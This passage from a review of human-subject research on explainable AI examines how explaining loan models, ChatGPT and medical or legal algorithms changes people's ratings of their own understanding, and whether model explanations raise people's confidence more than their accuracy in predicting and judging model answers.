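Researchers can also ask each person for only one rating. In *How generating explanations affects individuals' perceptions* (2021), 155 people read about weather forecasting with AI, some of them wrote an explanation, and all of them then rated their knowledge. Since nobody rated themselves twice, initial elevation and the hint in a repeated question cannot explain a difference between the groups. However, the researcher can compare only group averages and cannot tell how far any one person's rating moved.

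None of these controls brings U back into the formula. Comparing groups can show that explaining lowers ratings, but not whether the lower ratings are more accurate. To find that out, researchers also have to test people or grade their explanations, on the same scale people used to rate themselves.

Suppose people rate their understanding of a loan model at 5.0 on average, then at 4.0 after trying to explain it, while a control group's average falls from 5.0 to 4.7. Explaining accounts for 0.7 points of the drop. If independent graders put the first group's understanding at 3.0, people overestimated themselves by 2 points before trying to explain the model and by 1 point afterwards, so the 1-point drop shows only half of the original gap. If the graders had instead put their understanding at 4.5, the same drop would have turned an overestimate of 0.5 into an underestimate of 0.5, and a researcher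 with only the ratings would have reported an illusion twice its real size.

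## What have re-rating studies found about AI systems?

In their loan experiment, Chromik and colleagues tested people's understanding as well as asking them to re-rate it, so the drop in ratings can be compared with the gap between ratings and test results. When they published the experiment in 2021, they knew of no earlier systematic study of the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI.

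### A loan model

Their model was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree learns from a random selection of the features, so the trees differ. A person could follow any one tree, but not all 100 voting together. The model used seven facts about each applicant and was correct on 83% of the loan requests the researchers tested it on.

The explanation display used SHAP, a popular software framework that calculates Shapley values. SHAP starts from a base value, here 32%, which was the share of loan requests in the data that ended in default. It then gives each fact about an applicant a positive or negative number of percentage points:

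predicted risk = 32% + sum of the contributions of the applicant's features

If an applicant's credit history contributed +30 points, three dependants −7 and everything else +5, the predicted risk would be 60%. These numbers apply only to that applicant. Because features interact, three dependants might contribute −2 or +4 points for someone else. Someone who wants to know how the model works in general has to infer this from many applicants' numbers.

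Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time. They could load another 16, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions and answered the eight prediction questions. Afterwards they saw their score, the model's predictions and the Shapley explanations for those predictions. They rated their understanding on the anchored seven-point scale after each stage.

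Chromik and colleagues ran this procedure twice. Forty people from a university mailing list went through it on a video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers, most of them with degrees, did it alone. The online workers also gave an initial rating after studying the model's predictions without explanations.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
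|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated group, ratings fell significantly after people wrote their explanations, and 19 of 40 participants lowered theirs by at least a point. In the online group, only 27 of 107 did so, and the average rating barely changed. Both groups did badly on the test. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

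Chromik and colleagues think that the moderated group noticed more gaps because they tried harder. That group spent 10.9 minutes on average writing their explanations, compared with 6.7 minutes online. But people may also lower their ratings to please a moderator. A third possible explanation is initial elevation bias, which would inflate the drop after writing only in the moderated group, because their rating before writing was their first. The online group had already rated themselves once. The researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, so any of these differences could be responsible.

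The test scores suggest that participants overestimated their understanding by much more than their ratings dropped after writing. With ratings converted so that 1 counts as 0% and 7 as 100%, the online group overestimated their understanding by 29 points before writing, and their ratings dropped by about 2 points afterward. The moderated group overestimated by 24 points and dropped by 11. For the online group, the overestimate and the drop are not close under any of the other conversions used earlier for this experiment. A researcher who had stopped after the written explanation would have concluded that online workers had almost no illusion of understanding.

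### Insight or a bad mark?

The online group's ratings fell by one point when they saw their scores, and 72 of the 107 people lowered their rating. Answering the questions had barely changed the ratings, which averaged 4.63 afterwards, even though people got more than five of the eight questions wrong on average.

Lowering a rating after seeing a poor score is reasonable, since the score is evidence of how well a person understands the model, but it doesn't require insight into the model. Someone who learns that they got two out of eight predictions right could change their rating from 5 to 3 without knowing which features they had misjudged. They could also have identified those features from the explanations beside the correct answers, but the ratings can't show whether they did.

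How far ratings fell depended on how many answers people got right and on what they seem to have expected. Moderated participants with four correct answers did not lower their ratings on average, while online participants with five did, even though five is more than two and a half times what guessing would give. The online participants may have compared their results with a perfect score of eight because they had no way to tell how hard the questions were.

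The scoring was also strict, because a near miss counted the same as a wild guess. The online group's answers were on average 1.22 places from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for guessing. The questions required more understanding than a rating of 4 implies, so some people who had been right to choose 4 may have lowered their rating after seeing their score. But the group's overall rating probably did not fall too far, since the final rating of 3.64 converts to 44%, still 11 points above its test score.

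No group re-rated their understanding without doing the tasks. However, the online participants' ratings moved by only 0.12 of a point between the second and fourth time they were asked, so repeated asking alone is unlikely to have caused the full-point fall that followed. There is no similar check on the moderated group's drop after writing.

Chromik and colleagues asked people whether the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. In the moderated group 85% agreed, and online 69% did, but these answers are also self-ratings. To test whether the scores gave people insight, researchers could show some participants only their score and others only the correct answers with explanations, then ask everyone to make predictions about eight new applicants. People who had learned what they misunderstood should make better predictions, or at least know which ones to doubt.

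Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what they misunderstood. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then came across an applicant who did not fit. Others remembered rules based on a few features, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. People relying on such rules would think they understood the model until they met an exception.

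### Explaining ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students to rate how well they understood how ChatGPT works. They excluded computer science students and used Rozenblit and Keil's example explanations of how a bow works to teach participants the seven-point scale. The students also rated how likely they were to hand in ready-made text from ChatGPT and how morally acceptable they found this.

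After the first ratings, 80 of the students wrote a step-by-step explanation of how ChatGPT produces its responses. The other 90 read a warning against using AI-generated text, based on a real message from Erasmus University Rotterdam. The warning covered fraud, the unreliable or non-existent sources behind some AI text, and the likelihood that detectors would catch AI-generated text. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

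Students' average rating of their own understanding was 4.17 at the start. It fell among those who wrote an explanation (p < .001) and rose among those who read the warning (p = .012), although the warning did not explain how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have felt they were supposed to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or may have defined "understanding" so loosely that any information about ChatGPT counted towards it.

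The explanations support this second possibility. About 36% of them described what ChatGPT can do or how to use it, as in "I ask it questions and it answers me". Students who took the question this way may have been right to rate themselves highly, because they did know how to use ChatGPT. Their ratings could then have fallen when the instructions asked for a chain of causes instead.

The rise in the warning group's ratings also makes that group a poor control. If explaining lowered ratings by 0.5 and the warning raised them by 0.3, the groups would differ by 0.8, which overstates the effect of explaining. The rise is still evidence against the idea that merely asking twice lowers ratings, since any such effect was smaller than the warning's.

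Elsayed and Verheyen excluded students who wrote no explanation or a nonsensical one, such as "I know how it works" or "It does everything". This could have made the drop in ratings look larger or smaller than it was. Suppose 20 of 100 students in the explanation group wrote nothing usable, and the other 80 lowered their ratings by 0.7 on average. If the 20 had kept their ratings the same, the average drop for all 100 would be 0.56. If they had lowered them by 2 points, it would be 0.96.

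Both are plausible. A student who writes "I know how it works" may feel as confident as ever, while one who leaves the page blank may have discovered they have nothing to say. Elsayed and Verheyen don't report how many students they excluded for this reason. The rule also applied only to the students who had to explain, so students who would have written nonsense could stay in the warning group. The two groups may therefore have ended up differing in effort or knowledge even if they started out comparable. A simple remedy is to have the warning group write an explanation after their second rating and exclude people from both groups by the same rule.

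The experiment did not test students' understanding. Elsayed and Verheyen looked at the type of explanation students gave but not its accuracy, so the lower ratings could be more or less accurate than the original ones. They found no supporting evidence on their other two questions. At the start, students who rated their understanding higher were more willing to hand in ChatGPT's text (a correlation of 0.40), but explaining ChatGPT did not make students less willing. Average willingness started at only 2.9 out of 7, which left little room for it to fall. Elsayed and Verheyen also note that students may not care how a chatbot works as long as it is useful.

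Some more recent research on ChatGPT concerns how well people understand the topics it explains. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster (Aslanov, 2025), reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. The poster may describe the same experiment as *Overconfidence without Understanding*. Aslanov defines the illusion as the difference between how people rate their ability to explain something and how they rate the explanation they then write. Both ratings concern explaining, so the meaning of the question is less likely to shift than if people were asked "How well do you understand it?" twice. The same design would work for questions about the chatbot itself.

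### People and algorithms as black boxes

Patients often can't see how either a doctor or an algorithm reaches a diagnosis. Two groups of researchers had people try to explain human or algorithmic decisions to test whether they overrate their understanding of the human ones more.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, people read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, according to Boston University's summary of the research, *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020). The averages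 in the table below come from Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the work.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three similar experiments with about 400 people each on Mechanical Turk. One compared a judge with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend if released on parole. Another compared a recruiter with an algorithm that reviews video interviews, and a third compared a radiologist with an algorithm that checks MRI scans for osteoarthritis, a joint disease.

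In these three experiments, each person rated their understanding only once, half before explaining the decision process and half afterwards. This rules out initial elevation and the hint in a repeated question, because nobody answered the same question twice. Everyone was asked to write an explanation, so people who disliked writing had the same reason to quit in both groups. Bonezzi and colleagues also screened out people unwilling to write before assigning groups, and they found no sign of uneven dropout. This makes their comparison safer than one that excludes people from only one group after assignment.

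In two further experiments with 400 people each, everyone rated themselves twice. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI* describes a similar comparison for a hospital service that prepares intravenous drugs.

| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after | Ratings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking skin scans for cancer | 5.08 | 4.52 | 3.99 | 3.83 | Two |
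| Preparing intravenous drugs | 5.65 | 4.51 | 3.30 | 3.27 | Two |
| Estimating the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 | One |
| Reviewing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 | One |
| Reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 | One |
| Reading MRI scans (later experiment) | 4.17 | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.72 | Two |

In every comparison, people claimed to understand the human better than the algorithm, and they lowered their rating for the human more. Ratings of the algorithms hardly changed for the skin scans and the intravenous drugs, but fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points in the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues.

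The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how they thought the scans were examined, which invites a guess. Bonezzi and colleagues told people to write "GAP" wherever they did not know or could not explain something, which draws attention to gaps in their understanding. According to *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, people who rated themselves twice also read, just before the second rating, that they "might have changed" their minds about how well they understood. This is an obvious hint, but ratings for the MRI algorithm fell about as much without it, when people rated themselves only once.

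The single-rating experiments are good evidence that trying to explain an algorithm, with this instruction, lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it. They don't show that describing gaps lowers ratings more than spending a few minutes thinking or writing about something else would, because the comparison group gave their ratings straight away.

A smaller drop in ratings for algorithms also doesn't show a smaller illusion. People who rate their understanding of the drug-preparing AI at 3.3 before and after explaining it may know almost nothing about it and be overrating themselves both times. People may really know more about what radiologists do than about what an MRI algorithm does, which would justify some of the difference in their first ratings. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test how much people knew, and doing so would have been difficult because most of the experiments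 concerned "an algorithm" without saying which one. Chromik and colleagues could write prediction questions because they had built a particular model.

### Ratings that change without new knowledge

One of the later experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues offers evidence of misjudgement that does not depend on the second rating. Before asking participants about a judge or an algorithm, they told half of them that it is easy to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and that even ordinary people are good at it. They told the other half that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Neither message described how judges or algorithms work.

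Bonezzi and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of two messages about a task. Those who read that the task was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, and the others rated theirs at 3.76. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have known about the same amount about judges. If they meant the same thing by "understand", at least one group's average must have been wrong. Ratings of the algorithm were nearly the same after either message, at 3.96 and 3.99.

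Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people judge how well they understand other humans partly by how well they understand what they themselves would do, and that they do this less with algorithms. In line with this, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of estimating the risk correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm. In the later MRI experiment, some people first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or algorithm. This lowered initial ratings of how well people understood the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 but did not significantly change the ratings for the algorithm.

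Other cues do affect ratings of algorithms. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people feel they understand an algorithm better if they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. As with the message about judges, participants didn't learn how anything worked, so their higher ratings can't reflect better understanding. The rise in ratings after the warning about ChatGPT could have a similar cause, although those students did learn a little about its weaknesses.

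This makes it hard to interpret ratings that rise after a real explanation. In one of the later experiments by Cadario and colleagues, people who saw a diagram of how the skin-cancer algorithm works rated their understanding at 5.71, compared with 4.20 for those who did not. The diagram contained information, so some of the difference may have been justified. But the researchers neither asked people to explain the algorithm afterwards nor tested what they had learned. The online workers in the loan experiment also rated themselves higher after seeing explanations, but after they saw their scores, their ratings fell by more than they had risen.

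Trying to explain an AI system lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in the moderated loan study, among the students who explained ChatGPT, and in the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues. It barely lowered them among the online loan workers or for the algorithms that check skin scans and prepare drugs. The type of system can't be the only reason the results differ, because both versions of the loan study used the same model. Effort, instructions and the number of earlier ratings also differed, and no study varied them one at a time.

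These experiments also don't show what people learn when their ratings do fall. Meyers and colleagues found that explaining a device lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things too. No researchers studying AI systems had people re-rate an unrelated topic, so students who failed to explain ChatGPT might have lowered their ratings for zippers just as much.

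## Do confidence and predictive accuracy rise together when explanations are shown?

A re-rating study can show that people's view of their own understanding has changed, but not whether it has become more accurate. To test that, researchers have to measure confidence and predictive accuracy in the same people, with and without explanations. If both rise by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. If confidence rises more, people become more overconfident, or less underconfident if they started that way.

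### Predicting GPT-4's next answer

Hong and Roth ran such an experiment with 28 students, most of whom used language models often. On each trial, the students saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a follow-up question that changed something in the original. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether GPT-4 would answer yes or no to the follow-up, and briefly gave their reasons. In one trial, GPT-4 had answered "no" to whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The follow-up asked whether you could if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

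In the first phase, participants made predictions without seeing explanations. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either the reasoning it wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while predictive accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Chance could easily explain a gain of two percentage points. Hong and Roth count 100 questions of each of seven types. If that means 700 separate answers in each phase, the students got 14 more right with explanations, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

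Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the researchers made the others by editing the original question according to a fixed procedure. The last column shows how often the model gave the same answer to both questions. These figures come from a separate analysis of the question sets, so they may not match the students' items exactly.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Change (points) | Model kept its first answer |
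|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65% |
| Swaps a key term for a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 | 60% |
| Reverses a condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% | +4 | 47% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
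| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 | |

Students' accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanation. They did well on questions with small edits, where predicting the same answer again was often correct. On questions with reversed conditions, they did worse than chance, with or without explanations. The study's guidelines described "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical way to reason, but the model kept its first answer on nearly half of these questions.

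Explanations helped only sometimes. The students' written reasons suggest that the most helpful explanations gave a rule that also covered the follow-up question. One student, for example, read an explanation that mentioned a programme giving eligible American pupils free or cheap lunches, and used this to predict a related answer about school meals. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed. Some were persuasive but irrelevant, and Hong and Roth describe students who gave up a correct prediction after reading one.

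### What does 4.38 out of 5 mean?

The guidelines support letting a rating of 1 stand for 50%, rather than 0%, when converting the ratings to percentages, with 5 standing for 100%. Under the guidelines, students who could not predict the answer at all were to choose 1 and guess, which would make them right about half the time.

| Meaning of the 1–5 scale | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations | Bias without explanations | Bias with explanations |
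|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 55% | 85% | −6 points | +21 points |
| 50% to 100% | 78% | 92% | +16 points | +29 points |

Bias rises by 27 points under the first conversion and 13 under the second. The choice of conversion determines whether the students appear to have started out slightly underconfident or already overconfident. If they were underconfident, part of the rise in confidence was a correction, but their confidence ended up far too high.

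Confidence rose by 1.17 steps on the scale and accuracy by 2 percentage points, so bias would stay the same only if each step equaled about 1.7 percentage points. That would be an odd conversion, because the whole scale, from "not confident at all" to "very confident", would then cover less than 7 points.

The order of the phases is a more serious problem, as it was in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, apparently with the same questions, and no group repeated the questions without explanations. The students could have become more confident because they had already thought about the questions, and practice could explain the small gain in accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that confidence rose much more than accuracy, but not how much of either change the explanations caused.

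### The researchers' reading

Hong and Roth are more positive about these results. They call the students' gains "modest and uneven", but conclude that explanations help people predict what a model will do. They count the students' higher confidence, along with the gain in accuracy, as a sign that explanations help.

Part of their evidence is that their two language-model judges improved, the weaker one (GPT-3.5 Turbo) by about 30 points and the stronger one (GPT-4.1) by 15. Explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer when it was wrong, by 20 to 30 points on follow-ups written by language models.

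The judges' gains are not comparable with the students', however, because the judges could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. When the weaker judge read the reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before answering, the averages across the seven question types were as follows:

| Weaker judge | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 52% | 85% |
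| Correct, counting refusals as errors | 44% | 74% |
| Correct when it made a prediction | 84% | 86% |

Almost all of the 30-point gain came from the judge making more predictions, with about the same accuracy as before. The same was true of the stronger judge. The students always had to give an answer, so their accuracy could not rise in this way. Their confidence did rise, which is closer to the judges predicting more often than to predicting more accurately.

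The judges' predictions also matched the students' poorly. A judge and a student predicted the same answer 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On the reversed conditions, the weaker judge agreed with the students only 30% of the time when both had explanations. The judges' large gains are therefore weak evidence that people would gain as much.

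### Confidence that the model is right

People can also misjudge how often a model's answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

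The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which the participants did not see. They compared both kinds of confidence with whether the answers were right, using calibration error and the area under the curve. A calibration error of 0 is perfect, and an area of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the calibration error first and the area second.

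| Model | The model's own confidence | People's confidence, ordinary explanations | People's confidence, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each from GPT-3.5, they were more confident in the right one about 59% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the formula Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, while the usual formula gives half.

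Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. The small GPT-4o model answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in their experiment.

A second experiment, with 179 people, tested the effect of wording and length. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in long, short and very short versions. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The very short ones gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

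In this experiment, people were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Length did not raise any of the other measures either.

Wording helps if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. The last column of the table simulates this using only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. Nobody saw a full set of matched explanations. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, calibration error was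 0.20 and the area 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

Knowing when a model is right is only part of understanding it. A doctor may spot a model's wrong answer but be unable to predict what it would answer if the patient were ten years older. Hong and Roth asked this kind of question.

In the experiments with exam questions, people had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at telling when the model was right. People's confidence seems to have come mainly from how the explanation read, which fits the effect of explanation length.

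### Explanations that feel helpful

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared how helpful people found different explanations with how well they then judged the answers. Each of 125 high-school graduates received eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

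The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Found it helpful | Judged the answer correctly | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
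|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not asked | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 60% | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 64% | 56% | 66% | 51% |
| Justification | 83% | 58% | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 60% | 68% | 47% |

People found the justifications most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answers, and the reasoning traces least helpful. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. It saw only the problem and R1's answer, and had to argue that the answer was correct, so it could not describe how R1 reached it. People's sense that the justifications helped them understand R1 is close to an illusion of understanding, though the study did not test what they knew about R1.

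The most helpful explanations did not lead to the most accurate judgements, but the differences are small. The trace and the two-sided arguments tied for the best accuracy, and the justifications were 2 points behind. Each group made about 200 judgements, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and justifications significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their figures do not support this. False trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answers, and was between 41% and 44% in the other groups. They suggest that people without explanations could not tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and only justifications raised that rate, by 4 points. The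 data better support the finding that traces and justifications made people accept more answers overall, most of them right.

The two-sided arguments look best because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. The same was true of summaries, though the changes were smaller. Asking a model to argue against its answer takes little compute, so the idea deserves a larger trial. However, it may make people who know the subject worse at judging answers. On problems that people said they could solve immediately, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw both sides. These were a small part of the responses, so this difference could also be due to chance.

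When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%). With two-sided arguments, people were more accurate when they found the arguments helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%). People may have trusted answers because the explanation seemed helpful, or called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

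### Studies in which accuracy kept up

Accuracy sometimes rises more than confidence when people are shown explanations. In Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, people who used an interactive display of the algorithm's workings had higher test scores and rated their understanding higher than the control group did, but the difference in scores was about twice the difference in ratings. With both measures converted to percentages, ratings exceeded scores by 23 points in the control group and 11 points in the display group.

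*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that some explanations raised people's accuracy but tended to lower their confidence. People predicted the outputs of models that classified beer reviews and news articles, and rated their confidence. Without explanations, they were right about 81% and 71% of the time, respectively. Explanations based on concepts, which are recurring themes that a method finds in the texts, raised their accuracy. The gain was significant with the paper's own method, and the paper reports that people also trusted the model more. Older concept methods also raised accuracy, but people tended to be less confident.

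The paper treats the lower confidence as a fault and attributes it to confusing explanations. For someone who was already overconfident, though, better predictions and lower confidence would both narrow the gap. There is reason for caution because the method's inventors also ran the comparison, and because participants made each prediction while looking at an explanation of the same case, which may have revealed the model's output.

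Explanations can also improve understanding that lasts beyond the case they explain. In *Why not both?* (2023), people worked with a model's predictions, some with explanations or estimates of the model's uncertainty, and later answered nine multiple-choice questions about the model. Those who had seen explanations did better than those who had seen only predictions, including on questions about what the model would do. Uncertainty estimates did not help in the same way. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists another study, by Wang and Yin, in which counterfactual explanations and displays of feature importance improved tested understanding, but cites Sixt and colleagues as finding the contrary.

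Explanations can also make people's estimates of a model's accuracy better or worse. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study of stock-price predictions in which explanations made people better at estimating whether the outputs were correct. It also cites an image-classification study in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw plausible ones.

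Studies that don't test people's predictions can't show whether accuracy rises with confidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, written explanations raised people's self-rated understanding and raised their trust by about a quarter of a point, but without such a test, the result could resemble either Hong and Roth's or Cheng and colleagues'.

### What the pattern depends on

The type of explanation probably matters a great deal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem coherent to people, from useful ones, which help them do a task, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model really works. An explanation can be plausible without being useful or faithful, and Sun warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence. A language model's fluent paragraph is usually plausible, while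 a bar chart of fifteen weights or a list of concepts takes some effort to read. That could be why confidence outran accuracy in Hong and Roth's study and not in the studies with charts or concepts, but the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show this. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence, because people's confidence in the same answers varied with wording and length.

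The choice of test items can change the result just as much. Hong and Roth do not report confidence for each type of question, but if the students were equally confident about all of them, their confidence with explanations would be 92%, counting a rating of 1 as 50%. They would be overconfident by 8 points on questions that changed "all" to "some" and by 52 points on questions that reversed a condition. A researcher who used only the first type might conclude that the students understood GPT-4 well. Easy items also leave little room for accuracy to improve, though confidence can still rise.

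The strength of the model giving the explanations also matters, at least when the judges are language models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's reasoning, it made predictions for 85% of the follow-ups and got 86% of those right. When it read the reasoning of the weaker GPT-3.5, it made predictions for 88% but got only 69% of those right, more than twice the error rate. Hong and Roth's students saw only GPT-4's explanations, so nobody knows whether people would react the same way.

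Models have improved a good deal since GPT-4. On general-knowledge questions like these, a stronger model will answer correctly more often, so a person who simply expects it to be right will predict its answers better. The same jump in confidence could then be closer to justified, even if the explanations taught people nothing about the model. To test whether they did, a researcher would need questions that the newer model often gets wrong, and would have to show explanations to half of the participants in the first phase and to the other half in the second.
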